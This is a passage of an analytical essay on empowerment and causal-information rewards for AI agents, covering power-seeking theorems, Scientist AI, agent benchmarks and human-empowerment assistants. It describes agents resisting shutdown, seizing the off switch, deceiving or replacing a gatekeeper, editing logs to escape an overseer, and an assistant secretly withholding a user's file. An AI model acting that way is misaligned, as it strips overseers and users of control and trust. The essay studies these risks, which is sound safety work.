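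The room with the switch, the lamp and the fan shows the difference. Suppose the agent can set all three by hand, and considers the chain, the fork and the reversed chain equally likely. It then has 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the wiring, which a reward for information gain gives it a reason to reduce and a reward for control does not. Turning on the switch yields no information, because it starts the lamp and the fan in every room. Lighting the lamp with the switch off starts the fan only in the chain, so this experiment yields an expected 0.92 bits. If the fan stays still, the agent can turn it by hand and see whether the lamp lights, which provides the last bit.

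Information gain can also reward an agent for learning about causes that nobody controls. An agent that can't tell whether the moon or the wind drives the tides can measure the water on calm days, with the moon in different positions. The moon's movement is a natural experiment because the local weather doesn't affect it. Empowerment gives the agent no reward for this, because nothing it does changes the tide. But some causes have no natural experiment, and in those cases a hidden common cause may still mislead the agent.

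Static reveals nothing about causal structure, so Yiu and colleagues' objection that agents seeking information gain get stuck in front of the noisy TV does not apply to agents seeking causal information. The main weakness of rewarding causal information is that all causal facts count equally. A bit of information about whether a drug cures a disease is rewarded as much as a bit about whether the pill's colour affects how fast it dissolves. The reward also includes no penalty for harm. Mantiuk and colleagues' agent, for example, slid into the lava while learning about ice.

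Computing the gain requires a set of possible models, and there are usually too many graphs to consider. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* helps with this by having a language model propose interventions based on its training text and the results so far. But if the true structure isn't among the models considered, an experiment can seem decisive when it has only distinguished between false models.

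Nor does information gain always work better in practice. Dai and colleagues' simulated learners recovered causal graphs better when they chose interventions for control.

### A scientist without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose "Scientist AI", a system that would understand the world without having goals in it. Its world model generates causal theories that could explain the data and gives each one a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. Training changes only the system's internal parameters, to fit a fixed dataset, and the system keeps no memory between questions.

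To help people choose experiments, the system would learn to estimate information gain from imaginary results:

1. It proposes an experiment.
2. It draws one of its theories at random, with more probable theories coming up more often.
3. It generates a result that the experiment might have if the theory were right.
4. It compares the probability of that result under the theory with its probability averaged over all theories.

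Suppose the chain and the fork are equally likely, and the system imagines lighting the lamp with the switch off. If it draws the chain, the fan starts. This result has probability 1 under the chain and 0.5 overall, and that ratio of two corresponds to a gain of 1 bit. One network would learn from many such cases to estimate the gain, and another would learn to propose experiments with a high gain. People would then run the experiments and add the results to the data.

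Most available data are text, which reflects its writers' mistakes, lies and aims. The Scientist AI would therefore record "somebody wrote X" as its observation and treat the truth of X as one possible cause of the writing, alongside others such as the writer's intentions. It would infer causes from records that other people had left. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a formal requirement, but they don't yet have a complete algorithm for it.

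### Whether choosing experiments is already acting

The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that a system that only answers questions will learn less than one that acts, because learners do better when they choose their own data. For example, a trial that can stop once its results are clear often needs only a fraction of the data that a fixed-size trial needs. The essay counts designing experiments as a kind of action. It also points out that an agent could always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

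On this view, a Scientist AI that proposes experiments is already partly an agent, and its users have a reason to let it do more. If people's work takes half the time in a research project, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues accepted that a question-answering system affects the world through its users. They also warned that a system designing experiments could tamper with its sources of information. They proposed to rule this out when setting up the experiment, and to have the Scientist AI check proposed experiments for harm.

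Bengio and colleagues go further in the 2026 version, which requires the training data for the system's core, now called the Predictor, to stay fixed throughout a training run. The Predictor would gain nothing by manipulating future data, because new results could enter only the dataset for a later run. Developers also couldn't select a version of the Predictor based on how its answers affected the world. Any agency the system needs would go into a separate program, the scaffold, whose criteria people could inspect.

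This reply works for the Predictor but not for the whole system, because the Predictor, the scaffold and the people together still choose experiments in order to learn. Bengio and colleagues' argument does not cover the safety of scaffolds that act as agents. But the essay's objection doesn't support a drive for control, because the advantage it describes comes from choosing informative data, which a reward for information already encourages.

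Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They group possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective, and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. The chance is at most this share multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase it. If the share were one in a billion and training could make it a hundred times larger, the limit would be one in ten million. They give reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but haven't measured either in a working system.

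Answers can also cause what they predict, as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) emphasises. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If it predicts that the bank will survive, that may come true as well. A system scored on accuracy could therefore pick whichever answer suited it. The 2025 proposal would let people ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, but they have to act in a world where people have seen it.

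In the 2026 version, the Predictor treats the release of an answer as an intervention and estimates its effects. If several answers would be self-fulfilling, the scaffold chooses among them by its stated criteria. The Predictor therefore has to model how its answers would affect people, and an agent would need the same information to calculate its own empowerment. Training does not reward the Predictor for using that information, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could still build it into a system that pursues goals.

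## Risks of an agent that seeks its own control

An agent whose only reward is empowerment has a reason to keep running. Suppose its actions can bring about eight distinguishable outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If somebody switches it off, all its actions have the same result, and its empowerment falls to log₂ 1, or 0 bits. The agent will therefore choose to stay on, even though nobody has given it a survival instinct or a penalty for stopping.

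Even the possibility of shutdown reduces the agent's control. If there is a 10% chance that an operator will switch it off before its actions take effect, and it can't influence her decision, its empowerment falls from 3 bits to 2.7. Disabling the switch would restore the lost 0.3 bits. If the agent controlled the switch itself, "off" would become a ninth outcome and its empowerment would rise to 3.17 bits. The objective therefore favours taking control of the off switch and never using it.

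The same calculation explains why the agent would collect options. An on-off device that works independently of everything else doubles the number of outcomes the agent can produce, so it adds one bit however many the agent already has. A key, a password or a bank balance works in the same way. The objective doesn't define how much control is enough, although the agent's horizon and number of actions limit how much it can have.

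The empowerment calculation treats people only as things that respond to the agent or don't. Suppose a gatekeeper decides whether a gate is open. If her decisions are unpredictable and unrelated to the agent's actions, the gate adds 0 bits. If she follows the agent's requests 90% of the time, it adds 0.53 bits, and if she always follows them, it adds 1 bit. The agent can raise this to 1 bit by earning her trust, deceiving her, threatening her or replacing her with a motor, and all four count equally in the formula.

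Empowerment doesn't reward using options, so an agent that can flood a building has no reason to do so, and would usually lose options if it did. The danger to people comes first from losing control to the agent, and from then depending on it when its objective gives no weight to their welfare.

### Agents that rebuild their world

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, tested whether an agent that seeks its own control would change its surroundings as well as move through them. They built a small Minecraft-style block world. At each turn, the agent could move in one of four directions, pick up or place a block in one of six directions, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. It could carry only one block at a time.

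Before each move, the agent estimated how much control it would have after each of these 12 actions. There are about 15 million billion sequences of 15 actions, so it simulated 1,000 at random and counted how many different positions they led to. It then took the action with the highest count. The researchers gave it an exact model of the world, so it had nothing to learn.

One experiment compared agents with three different bodies in a world of 3 by 3 by 8 blocks. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the blocks to build staircases. A flying agent, for which blocks were only obstacles, cleared a shaft down the middle. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it couldn't have got out of a hole. Its empowerment estimate still counted the positions it could have reached by digging, so irreversible actions that it never took raised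 the estimate.

Salge and colleagues also calculated how much control each kind of agent would have if it took the builder's place. The climbing and flying agents each built worlds that suited their own bodies better than the other's. The climbing agent sometimes made the world better for a flying agent too, but only by accident. A second climber could have used the first one's stairs. An agent with the same needs as people might therefore improve the world for them, but software doesn't need breathable air or farmland.

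Other versions of the world contained lava, which killed any agent next to it. A dead agent can't move, so its empowerment is 0 bits. When a line of lava divided the world, the agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the lava and crossed to the larger side. Each step gave it a little more control than the one before, so it built a bridge without planning to.

In another version, the lava spread across the ground. Some agents built an island, some dug a cave and sealed the entrance, and some stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. None died in about 50 trials. Salge and colleagues rightly present this as sensible behaviour that nobody had to program. But the agents would have responded the same way to anything that threatened their movement, including a person trying to switch them off.

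### Power as a means

Many researchers worry that AI systems will seek power even if nobody rewards them for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things, such as survival and resources, help with almost any goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

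Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this idea a formal basis. They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R is a reward function, which gives every state a score. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to the current step's. V* is the largest total discounted reward that any policy could collect under R, starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

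If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can move to any of k states and stay there has a power of k/(k + 1), the expected value of the largest of k such numbers.

| States the agent can reach and stay in | Empowerment | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (switched off) | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.89 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.999 |

Empowerment and power are both lowest when the agent is off, but as the number of states grows, empowerment keeps rising while power levels off. Going from 8 states to 1,024 adds 7 bits to empowerment but only 0.11 to power, because the best of eight random rewards is already close to the maximum. By these measures, an agent that sought control for its own sake would have a stronger incentive to keep accumulating options than one that needed them for another goal.

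The two measures also treat time differently. Empowerment depends on a chosen number of steps, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which it keeps changing according to whether that number is odd or even. Empowerment also counts only the outcome at the last step. In another of their examples, two states have the same empowerment for any number of steps but differ in power, because only one of them lets the agent choose an intermediate state and a later state independently.

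Turner and colleagues' main result is about which behaviour is best for most reward functions. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up permanently in any of nine states, one of which is "off". If the nine states have different rewards, "off" gets the highest reward in one-ninth of the possible arrangements of those rewards, so avoiding shutdown is best in the other eight-ninths. They prove that in any finite world of this kind, if the agent can reach at least one other state and stay there, ending up somewhere other than "off" is best in at least as many arrangements as shutdown is.

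### Objections to the result

Counting arrangements doesn't show how likely each one is, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some are much more likely than others because designers try to choose good rewards. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and behaves optimally, and they say that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the analysis to nearly optimal agents, but it doesn't address agents that see only part of the state or how likely each arrangement is.

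The route to a state with more power may not be the best one for most reward functions. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and another to a state with a power of 0.67, but the first route is best for only a third of reward functions. This can happen because power is an average, which can be higher for a route that is less often the best.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the first claim doesn't establish the second or third, because agents have several goals and weigh them against each other. For example, money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he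 could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) agrees that the theorems make substantial assumptions about the agent's situation, but defends a "kernel of truth" in the thesis. It argues that power, under several definitions, is a convergent goal to varying degrees. It doesn't defend the claim that this makes advanced AI catastrophically dangerous.

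Thorstad also argues that language models understand instructions too well to pursue a badly specified goal regardless of the harm. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave good moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not predict how an agent trained on a reward will act.

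### Power as the goal

The dispute over Thorstad's second claim doesn't arise for an agent that maximises its own empowerment. Control is already its objective, so nobody has to show that a desire for coffee or for a cure would lead it to seek control. His bank example doesn't apply either, because an agent that only maximises empowerment has no concern for other people that could outweigh the gain.

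The third claim remains open, because an agent can pursue control without being able to get much of it. Training on an empowerment reward also might not produce an agent that pursues empowerment in new situations. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to collect keys although its designers had trained it to open chests. Similarly, an agent trained on empowerment in mazes might learn only to stand in open spaces. It would then be harmless in a laboratory with off switches, but would have learned less than its designers hoped.

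### Control over overseers

Turner and colleagues give an example of how knowledge gives an agent more power in an unchanged world. An agent can reach five final states, but two of them require one particular action each, out of an astronomically large number. Their standard definition assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, so they add a second version based on the policies the agent actually knows. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's power on that version grows as follows:

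| What the agent knows | Power, given what it knows | True empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 0.50 | 2.32 bits |
| How to reach three of the five states | 0.75 | 2.32 bits |
| How to reach all five | 0.83 | 2.32 bits |

This second version of power is a form of achievable control.

Knowledge can also increase an agent's control when the world includes an overseer. In an invented example, a company forbids an agent to copy a certain file. Copying the file creates a log entry, and an overseer who reads the log switches the agent off if she finds it. If we count only whether the agent has copied the file and whether it is still running, it can bring about two outcomes. It can copy the file and be switched off, or leave the file alone and stay on. This gives it 1 bit of empowerment. If it can also edit the log, it can produce all four combinations, including copying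 the file and staying on, which gives it 2 bits.

Editing the log works if the causal structure is a chain, where the overseer relies on the log, but not if it is a fork, where she watches the file directly and the log is only a by-product. An agent that learns by trial and error would have to test this, and would be switched off if the test failed. An agent with a correct causal model can work out the answer in advance. Causal knowledge therefore matters most where trial and error is least useful to the agent, including in attempts to get around its overseers.

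Language models learn a great deal from text, and an agent could learn how logs and audits work the same way, without experimenting on its overseers. Causal knowledge would also help an agent foresee the harm it might do to people, but a reward for its own control gives it no reason to avoid that harm.

### Limits on what the agent would do

An agent with a short horizon doesn't respond to many dangers until they are close. If it looks 15 seconds ahead, a shutdown planned for the evening won't affect its behaviour until 15 seconds beforehand. The agents facing the spreading lava also reacted little until it had begun to restrict their movement. But a short horizon doesn't prevent elaborate behaviour. The agents that bridged the lava did so by taking whichever single step gave them more control.

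Having few actions also limits an agent's empowerment. With m actions and a horizon of n steps, empowerment can't exceed n × log₂ m, however large the world is. A thermostat that can only turn a boiler on or off has at most 5 bits over five steps. This limit hardly constrains a system that can write programs or send emails, because the number of possible programs and emails is enormous.

An agent that maximises empowerment favours predictable places, and people are often unpredictable. Salge and colleagues report earlier work in which unpredictable agents added noise and reduced the empowerment of an agent that interacted with them. The simplest response is to avoid unpredictable people, but an agent could also make the people around it more predictable, for example by limiting what they can do. Its choice would depend on which was easier and on how much the people could do for it.

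An agent that learns its own model may never discover the opportunities it would exploit, because unexplored places can look worthless to it. This makes a simple agent safer, but the protection disappears if its designers reward it for exploring or give it a good model to start with.

### Evidence from language-model agents

Nobody seems to have trained a leading language model to maximise its own empowerment, but researchers have measured how much control leading models exert and how often they take more than they need.

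*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* measures the first of these, effective empowerment. Its estimator, EELMA, turns text descriptions of states and actions into lists of numbers, then trains networks to identify which of a set of possible later states actually followed. If knowing the agent's action makes this much easier, the action carried a lot of information about what followed, so the estimate is high.

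In three of four kinds of simulated website, agents with more effective empowerment did better at their tasks (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94). The fourth, an online shop, showed no such relationship, possibly because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. When the researchers pooled the results from all four, the correlation was only 0.39.

They also ran an experiment that bears more directly on risk. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and left the username and password on a separate page. GPT-4o, with a memory of its previous step, found the details and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Actions that entered valid details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 bits for invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, but this estimate can be.)

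This shows that the measure can detect when an agent gains control, even if nobody has listed such moments beforehand. It doesn't show that GPT-4o was seeking power, because the model had to log in to do the tasks. The researchers note that high empowerment does not necessarily mean power-seeking.

If the measure is used as an alarm, it can raise false alarms and miss real dangers. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, left the simulated version of Reddit for outside pages, mostly on the real site, in 43 of 106 runs. This raised its score even though it failed its tasks, and the researchers think the model was often confused. In a simulated retail service, smaller models scored higher because they invented invalid commands and got many different error messages. The measure also misses indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide, so it might not detect an agent that was manipulating its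 overseer.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether models take power they don't need. The researchers made seven frontier models the administrators of an isolated Linux computer and gave each a series of maintenance tasks. One task was to create an account that could only read certain files. A model that also gave itself unlimited access would count as power-seeking. In some conditions, the instructions warned that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests.

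Language models judged the records, and the researchers used human judgements to correct for the judges' errors. The corrected estimates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5% per model, over 2,800 tasks in all. When the researchers explicitly told models to seek power, the judges detected it every time, so the test could detect obvious cases. Other problems, including gaming the tests and resisting changes to the model's goals, were more pronounced.

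These results count against the view that today's models routinely grab power when it would be useful. They are less informative about rare events. The tests averaged 400 tasks per model, so a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand tasks would have only about a one-in-three chance of appearing at all for a given model. The results also can't show what a model would do if its developers rewarded it for control.

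Serious incidents can also have causes other than an empowerment reward. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and nobody reported that an empowerment reward was involved.

### Limiting what counts as control

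One remedy is to count only some of the agent's effects. If a household robot's reward depends only on how many positions it can reach, it gets no direct credit for influencing the people in the house. Salge and colleagues used this restriction for a different reason, and their agents still dug tunnels, built bridges and dammed lava because all of these affected where they could go. The robot could likewise still have a reason to influence people, because a person who locks a door or presses the off switch affects where it can go.

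The restriction therefore limits what the agent is trying to control but not the means it may use. It also reduces what the agent has reason to learn. A robot rewarded only for controlling its own position has no reason to learn how a lamp works unless the lamp affects its movement, so the designer gives up some of the causal knowledge the reward was supposed to produce.

### Mixing control with a task

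A designer can also add empowerment as a small bonus on top of a task reward. The agent then weighs control against the task, as Thorstad weighs other concerns when he decides not to rob the bank. How well this works depends on how heavily the bonus is weighted. If the task gives at most 10 points and each bit of control gives 1, an agent earns more by controlling eleven independent on-off switches than by finishing the task. If the agent has few actions and a short horizon, the designer can calculate the largest possible bonus and set the weight low enough that the bonus never exceeds the task reward.

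But even an agent with no bonus for control may have a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't earn more task reward once it is off. Reducing the weight on control therefore brings back the original dispute about instrumental convergence. A good task reward would make the agent accept shutdown when people want it to stop, but the designer would then have to specify that reward correctly, which an objective without external goals was meant to make unnecessary.

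People could also watch the agent and give it negative feedback whenever it takes too much control. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that this may teach it to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is monitoring it closely. Power often helps an agent get results that people reward, so an agent that gains power unnoticed can still earn those rewards without receiving the negative feedback.

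### Penalising gains in power

A more direct remedy is to build the penalty into the objective. An early suggestion was to minimise the agent's empowerment, since an agent with less control should have fewer side effects. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) objects that empowerment depends too much on how a designer encodes the actions. For example, if a designer packages a ten-step routine as a single action, one-step empowerment may rise even though the agent can do nothing new.

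Attainable utility preservation, the alternative proposed there, penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the penalty for taking action a in state s as

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The baseline action a₀ is usually to do nothing. The agent receives its task reward minus a multiple of the penalty.

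Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, and could score 5 on each after doing nothing. If stealing a password would let it score 8 and 7, the penalty is 3 + 2 = 5. If breaking a tool would reduce the scores to 3 and 5, the penalty is 2. The formula penalises losses as well as gains, which helps remove any incentive to manipulate or protect particular abilities. It can also discourage the robot from disabling its off switch. If the operator is about to press the switch, the robot could pursue neither goal after doing nothing, but could still pursue both after disabling the switch, so the penalty for disabling it is large.

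The auxiliary goals needn't resemble what people care about. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found that a single randomly generated goal was enough for their simulated agents to complete tasks while avoiding many side effects. The result is encouraging, but it comes from simulations in which the agents weren't trying to outwit anyone.

The formula penalises the robot for the password only once, when the robot steals it. From the next step on, the baseline already includes the password, so using it brings no further penalty. If the password earns the robot 1 extra point per step for 20 steps and the weighted penalty is 5, stealing it raises the robot's total score. A larger penalty would prevent the theft, but it might also stop the robot from picking up a key it needs for its task.

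The penalty also depends on what the robot knows, because the robot has to estimate both Q-values from its own experience or model. If it doesn't realise that a lever disables the off switch, it will calculate no penalty for pulling the lever. Better causal knowledge would correct this mistake, but it would also make the robot more capable of escaping control.

Attainable utility preservation is difficult to combine with an empowerment reward, however, because most ways of gaining control also change how well the agent could pursue other goals. A strong penalty would cancel much of the reward and leave the agent little reason to go anywhere or build anything, while a weak one would still allow it to accumulate control. The method is better suited to an agent with a different main objective, such as completing a task or empowering the person it assists, as in *Training LLM Agents to Empower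 Humans* (2025).

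## Rewarding an AI for people's control instead of its own

A designer can keep the empowerment formula and change whose control it measures. Human empowerment is the most information that a person's actions can pass to her later observations. An assistant can maximise it without knowing what she wants to do. Such an assistant has a reason to unlock doors for her, stay out of her way and protect her from injury, because an injured person can do less.

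*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes empowerment as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself. Robots can't reliably interpret a word like "harm", so Salge and Polani replaced each law with a channel whose capacity the robot should keep high.

| Asimov's law | Channel | Resulting behaviour |
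|---|---|---|
| Protect people | From the person's actions to the person's sensors | Removes barriers and threats, and doesn't get in the way |
| Obey people | From the person's actions to the robot's sensors | Stays where the person can affect it, and responds consistently |
| Preserve itself | From the robot's actions to the robot's sensors | Avoids damage and getting stuck |

In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path but doesn't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because she can then walk past. The robot has an incentive to block the beam only when she is close enough to cross it within the time horizon. If the robot stands right beside her, it lowers her empowerment because it becomes an obstacle.

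The channel for obedience rewards the robot for responding consistently to a person, whatever the response is. A robot that always turned left when someone pointed right would score as well as one that always turned right. Salge and Polani expect people to learn how the robot responds and then use their own movements as commands.

### Helping without guessing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested human empowerment on real people. They gave an assistant the reward

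R = R_original + c × E_human,

where R_original covers general aims such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the person's estimated empowerment, and c sets how much it counts.

Du and colleagues first used a grid in which a simulated person walks towards a goal but can't move heavy blocks. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. It simulated 1,000 random trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of different end states. They compared this assistant with others that inferred the goal from the person's steps. The results below are from 100 trials in which four blocks shut the person in at the centre of the grid.

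| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps, if successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so the block stayed. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure but was slower, because it opened up the grid in general instead of clearing one path.

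Du and colleagues then turned to Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot that couldn't see the flags could change the player's inputs. Calculating empowerment would have been too slow, so they estimated it by simulating ten random continuations from each state and measuring how much the lander's final position varied. Twenty people played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the empowerment bonus. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. With the bonus, they also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their own control higher too (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but this difference wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

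Variation in the outcome is a crude substitute for control, because a dial with random effects produces as much variation as one that works. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes the noise is small and the same everywhere. The measure may have worked for the lander because the lander responds predictably to its thrusters.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, went back to mutual information. Their assistant maximises the person's effective empowerment, which depends on what she actually does:

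E = average of Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ).

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, s⁺ is a state a random number of steps later, and γ is the discount rate. To estimate the mutual information, they trained a network to distinguish states that followed an action from states that didn't, much as EELMA does for language-model agents. This contrastive method doesn't need a model that predicts every detail of the next state. It outperformed earlier methods in harder versions of the block grid and also worked in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game.

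Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on how well the person does at her own goals on average. The proof assumes that she is more likely to choose better actions, that she can eventually reach every state, and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all the states. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If people are equally likely to want anything, more options help on average, but real people want some things far more than others.

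Using her actual behaviour also has drawbacks. If she always leaves the lamp on, the assistant gets no reward for keeping the switch working in case she changes her mind. If she leaves it on nine times out of ten, the assistant would score higher if it made her less decided.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation whose total probability, as estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the next four words have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90% and 40%. The running products are 95%, 86%, 77% and 31%, so the assistant suggests the first three words and leaves the fourth to the programmer. Predictable text involves little choice, so the programmer loses little control by not typing it and reaches her next decision sooner.

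But predictability is an imperfect guide to which decisions matter. A variable's name can be unimportant even if it is hard to predict, and the AI may easily predict a standard security setting that is wrong for this program.

### When someone wants to give up an option

Suppose a writer has finished a novel and drafted four endings. On any day she can put any of the four in the file, or send the file to the printer, which fixes the current ending for good. She wants to send it. An assistant that runs her email can send the file, or hold it back and blame a technical fault. If the assistant counts only what can happen to the book, her empowerment over ten days is as follows.

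| | First day | Each of the next nine days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant lets her send it | 5 outcomes, 2.32 bits | 1 outcome, 0 bits | 2.32 bits |
| The assistant holds it back | 4 outcomes, 2 bits | 4 outcomes, 2 bits | 20 bits |

The assistant gives up 0.32 bits of the writer's control on the first day to preserve 2 bits on every later day. As a result, she keeps all her endings but never publishes the book. Her options are valuable to her largely because she can eventually choose one, but the objective does not reward choosing.

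Du and colleagues saw something similar in Lunar Lander. When they gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A landing ends the game, so a copilot rewarded mainly for preserving the ability to manoeuvre scores higher by preventing it.

One reply is that the assistant's model of the writer's life leaves out too much. A published author has readers, income and time for another book, so a model that included these might show that printing increases her options. This is right about many choices that seem to reduce a person's options, but some choices, such as donating a kidney, do reduce them, and the person may still be glad to have made them.

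Effective empowerment doesn't reliably solve the problem either. If she is certain to send the file, her action carries no information. If the assistant blocks her and she keeps trying to send it, her actions still carry none, so the assistant gains nothing by blocking her. But if she gives up and goes back to changing the ending, her actions carry information again, and blocking her increases the assistant's reward.

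Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by the goals a person could attain. For each possible goal g, they estimate C_g, the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, reduced for delay. Her power is

I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ.

The exponent ζ, which they suggest setting to 2, gives more weight to goals she can attain reliably. If she can attain any of k goals with certainty, her power is log₂ k bits, the same as her empowerment. The writer has eight possible goals for the book, since each of the four endings can be printed or unprinted. Holding the file back makes the four printed goals unattainable and cuts her power from about 3 bits to 2. A robot rewarded only for her present power would therefore let her send the file.

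Such a robot would also check that a person meant the order she gave. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and for whom each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1%. By their formula, her capability is 0.89 if the robot obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot asks once and then obeys.

They prove this result for a robot that ignores the future entirely. Under their long-term objective, a patient robot tries to minimise the sum of 2^(−power) over time. With the simplest settings and no discounting, letting the writer print on the first day gives 1/8 + 9 ≈ 9.1, while holding the file back for ten days gives 10/4 = 2.5, so the patient robot would block her. Making the robot impatient solves this problem, but also leaves it with no reason to protect her from later harm.

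A more direct remedy is to combine empowerment with evidence about what the person wants. Du and colleagues suggest such a hybrid, and Heitzig and Potham note that the equal weights on goals in their formula could be replaced by weights learned from her behaviour. An assistant that knew she wanted to publish would help her do it. But the assistant would again have to infer what she wants, which human empowerment was meant to avoid, and it could get it wrong.

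Simply giving people what they ask for carries a different risk. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that systems optimised for short-term satisfaction may undermine users' long-term empowerment.

### Cannell's argument and his critics

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues that an aligned AI might need to pursue little besides human empowerment. People disagree about what to do with wealth, health and power, but almost everyone wants the options they provide. Instrumental convergence is usually a reason to fear AI, but Cannell uses it to argue that an AI could serve many different values by giving people the means to pursue them. The further ahead people plan, the more their present aims consist of gaining such means, so the AI wouldn't need a detailed account of their distant goals.

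Critics in the discussion of Cannell's post objected that an AI that cared only about people's long-term empowerment would always advise against a $100 meal, because the money could buy something later. Cannell accepts this and says it is why his title includes "almost". He would have the AI model people's short-term enjoyment separately, which he considers much easier than modelling their long-term values.

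That concession helps with the meal but not with the novel, because publishing a book or having a child isn't a short-term pleasure, and people can want either for decades. Somebody still has to tell the AI when a person should stop accumulating means and use them. Measuring means in bits also overstates what extra means are worth to someone with a goal, who usually gains little from having a thousand options instead of eight.

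*My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, a long review of his posts, disputes his account of human motives. People may do things that increase their empowerment because of an innate drive, because they have found from experience that it is useful, or because they have reasoned or learned from others that it is. Cannell explains the pursuit of social status mostly by learning and planning. The review favours an innate drive, because some people care about status much more than others do and the difference seems partly genetic. That would be odd if people wanted status only because it was useful.

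If people value status or friendship for its own sake, an AI that treated these only as means would trade them away too readily. People with different values can still want similar resources, as Cannell argues, but innate motives are evidence against reducing those values to a desire for resources.

Other critics worried that people would use their power badly, or that an AI might remove every challenge from their lives. Cannell mostly agrees that empowered people could make mistakes that a perfectly aligned AI ruler would avoid. Many people would accept that risk to remain in charge, but it means human empowerment can't guarantee a good outcome.

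### What the assistant has to know about the person

An agent can learn about its own control by varying its actions at random and seeing what happens, but an assistant usually can't vary a person's actions this way. It sees what the person chose to do, may not know why, and has to work out what would have happened if they had acted differently. As Salge and Polani point out, it must also know which actions are open to the person and what they can perceive.

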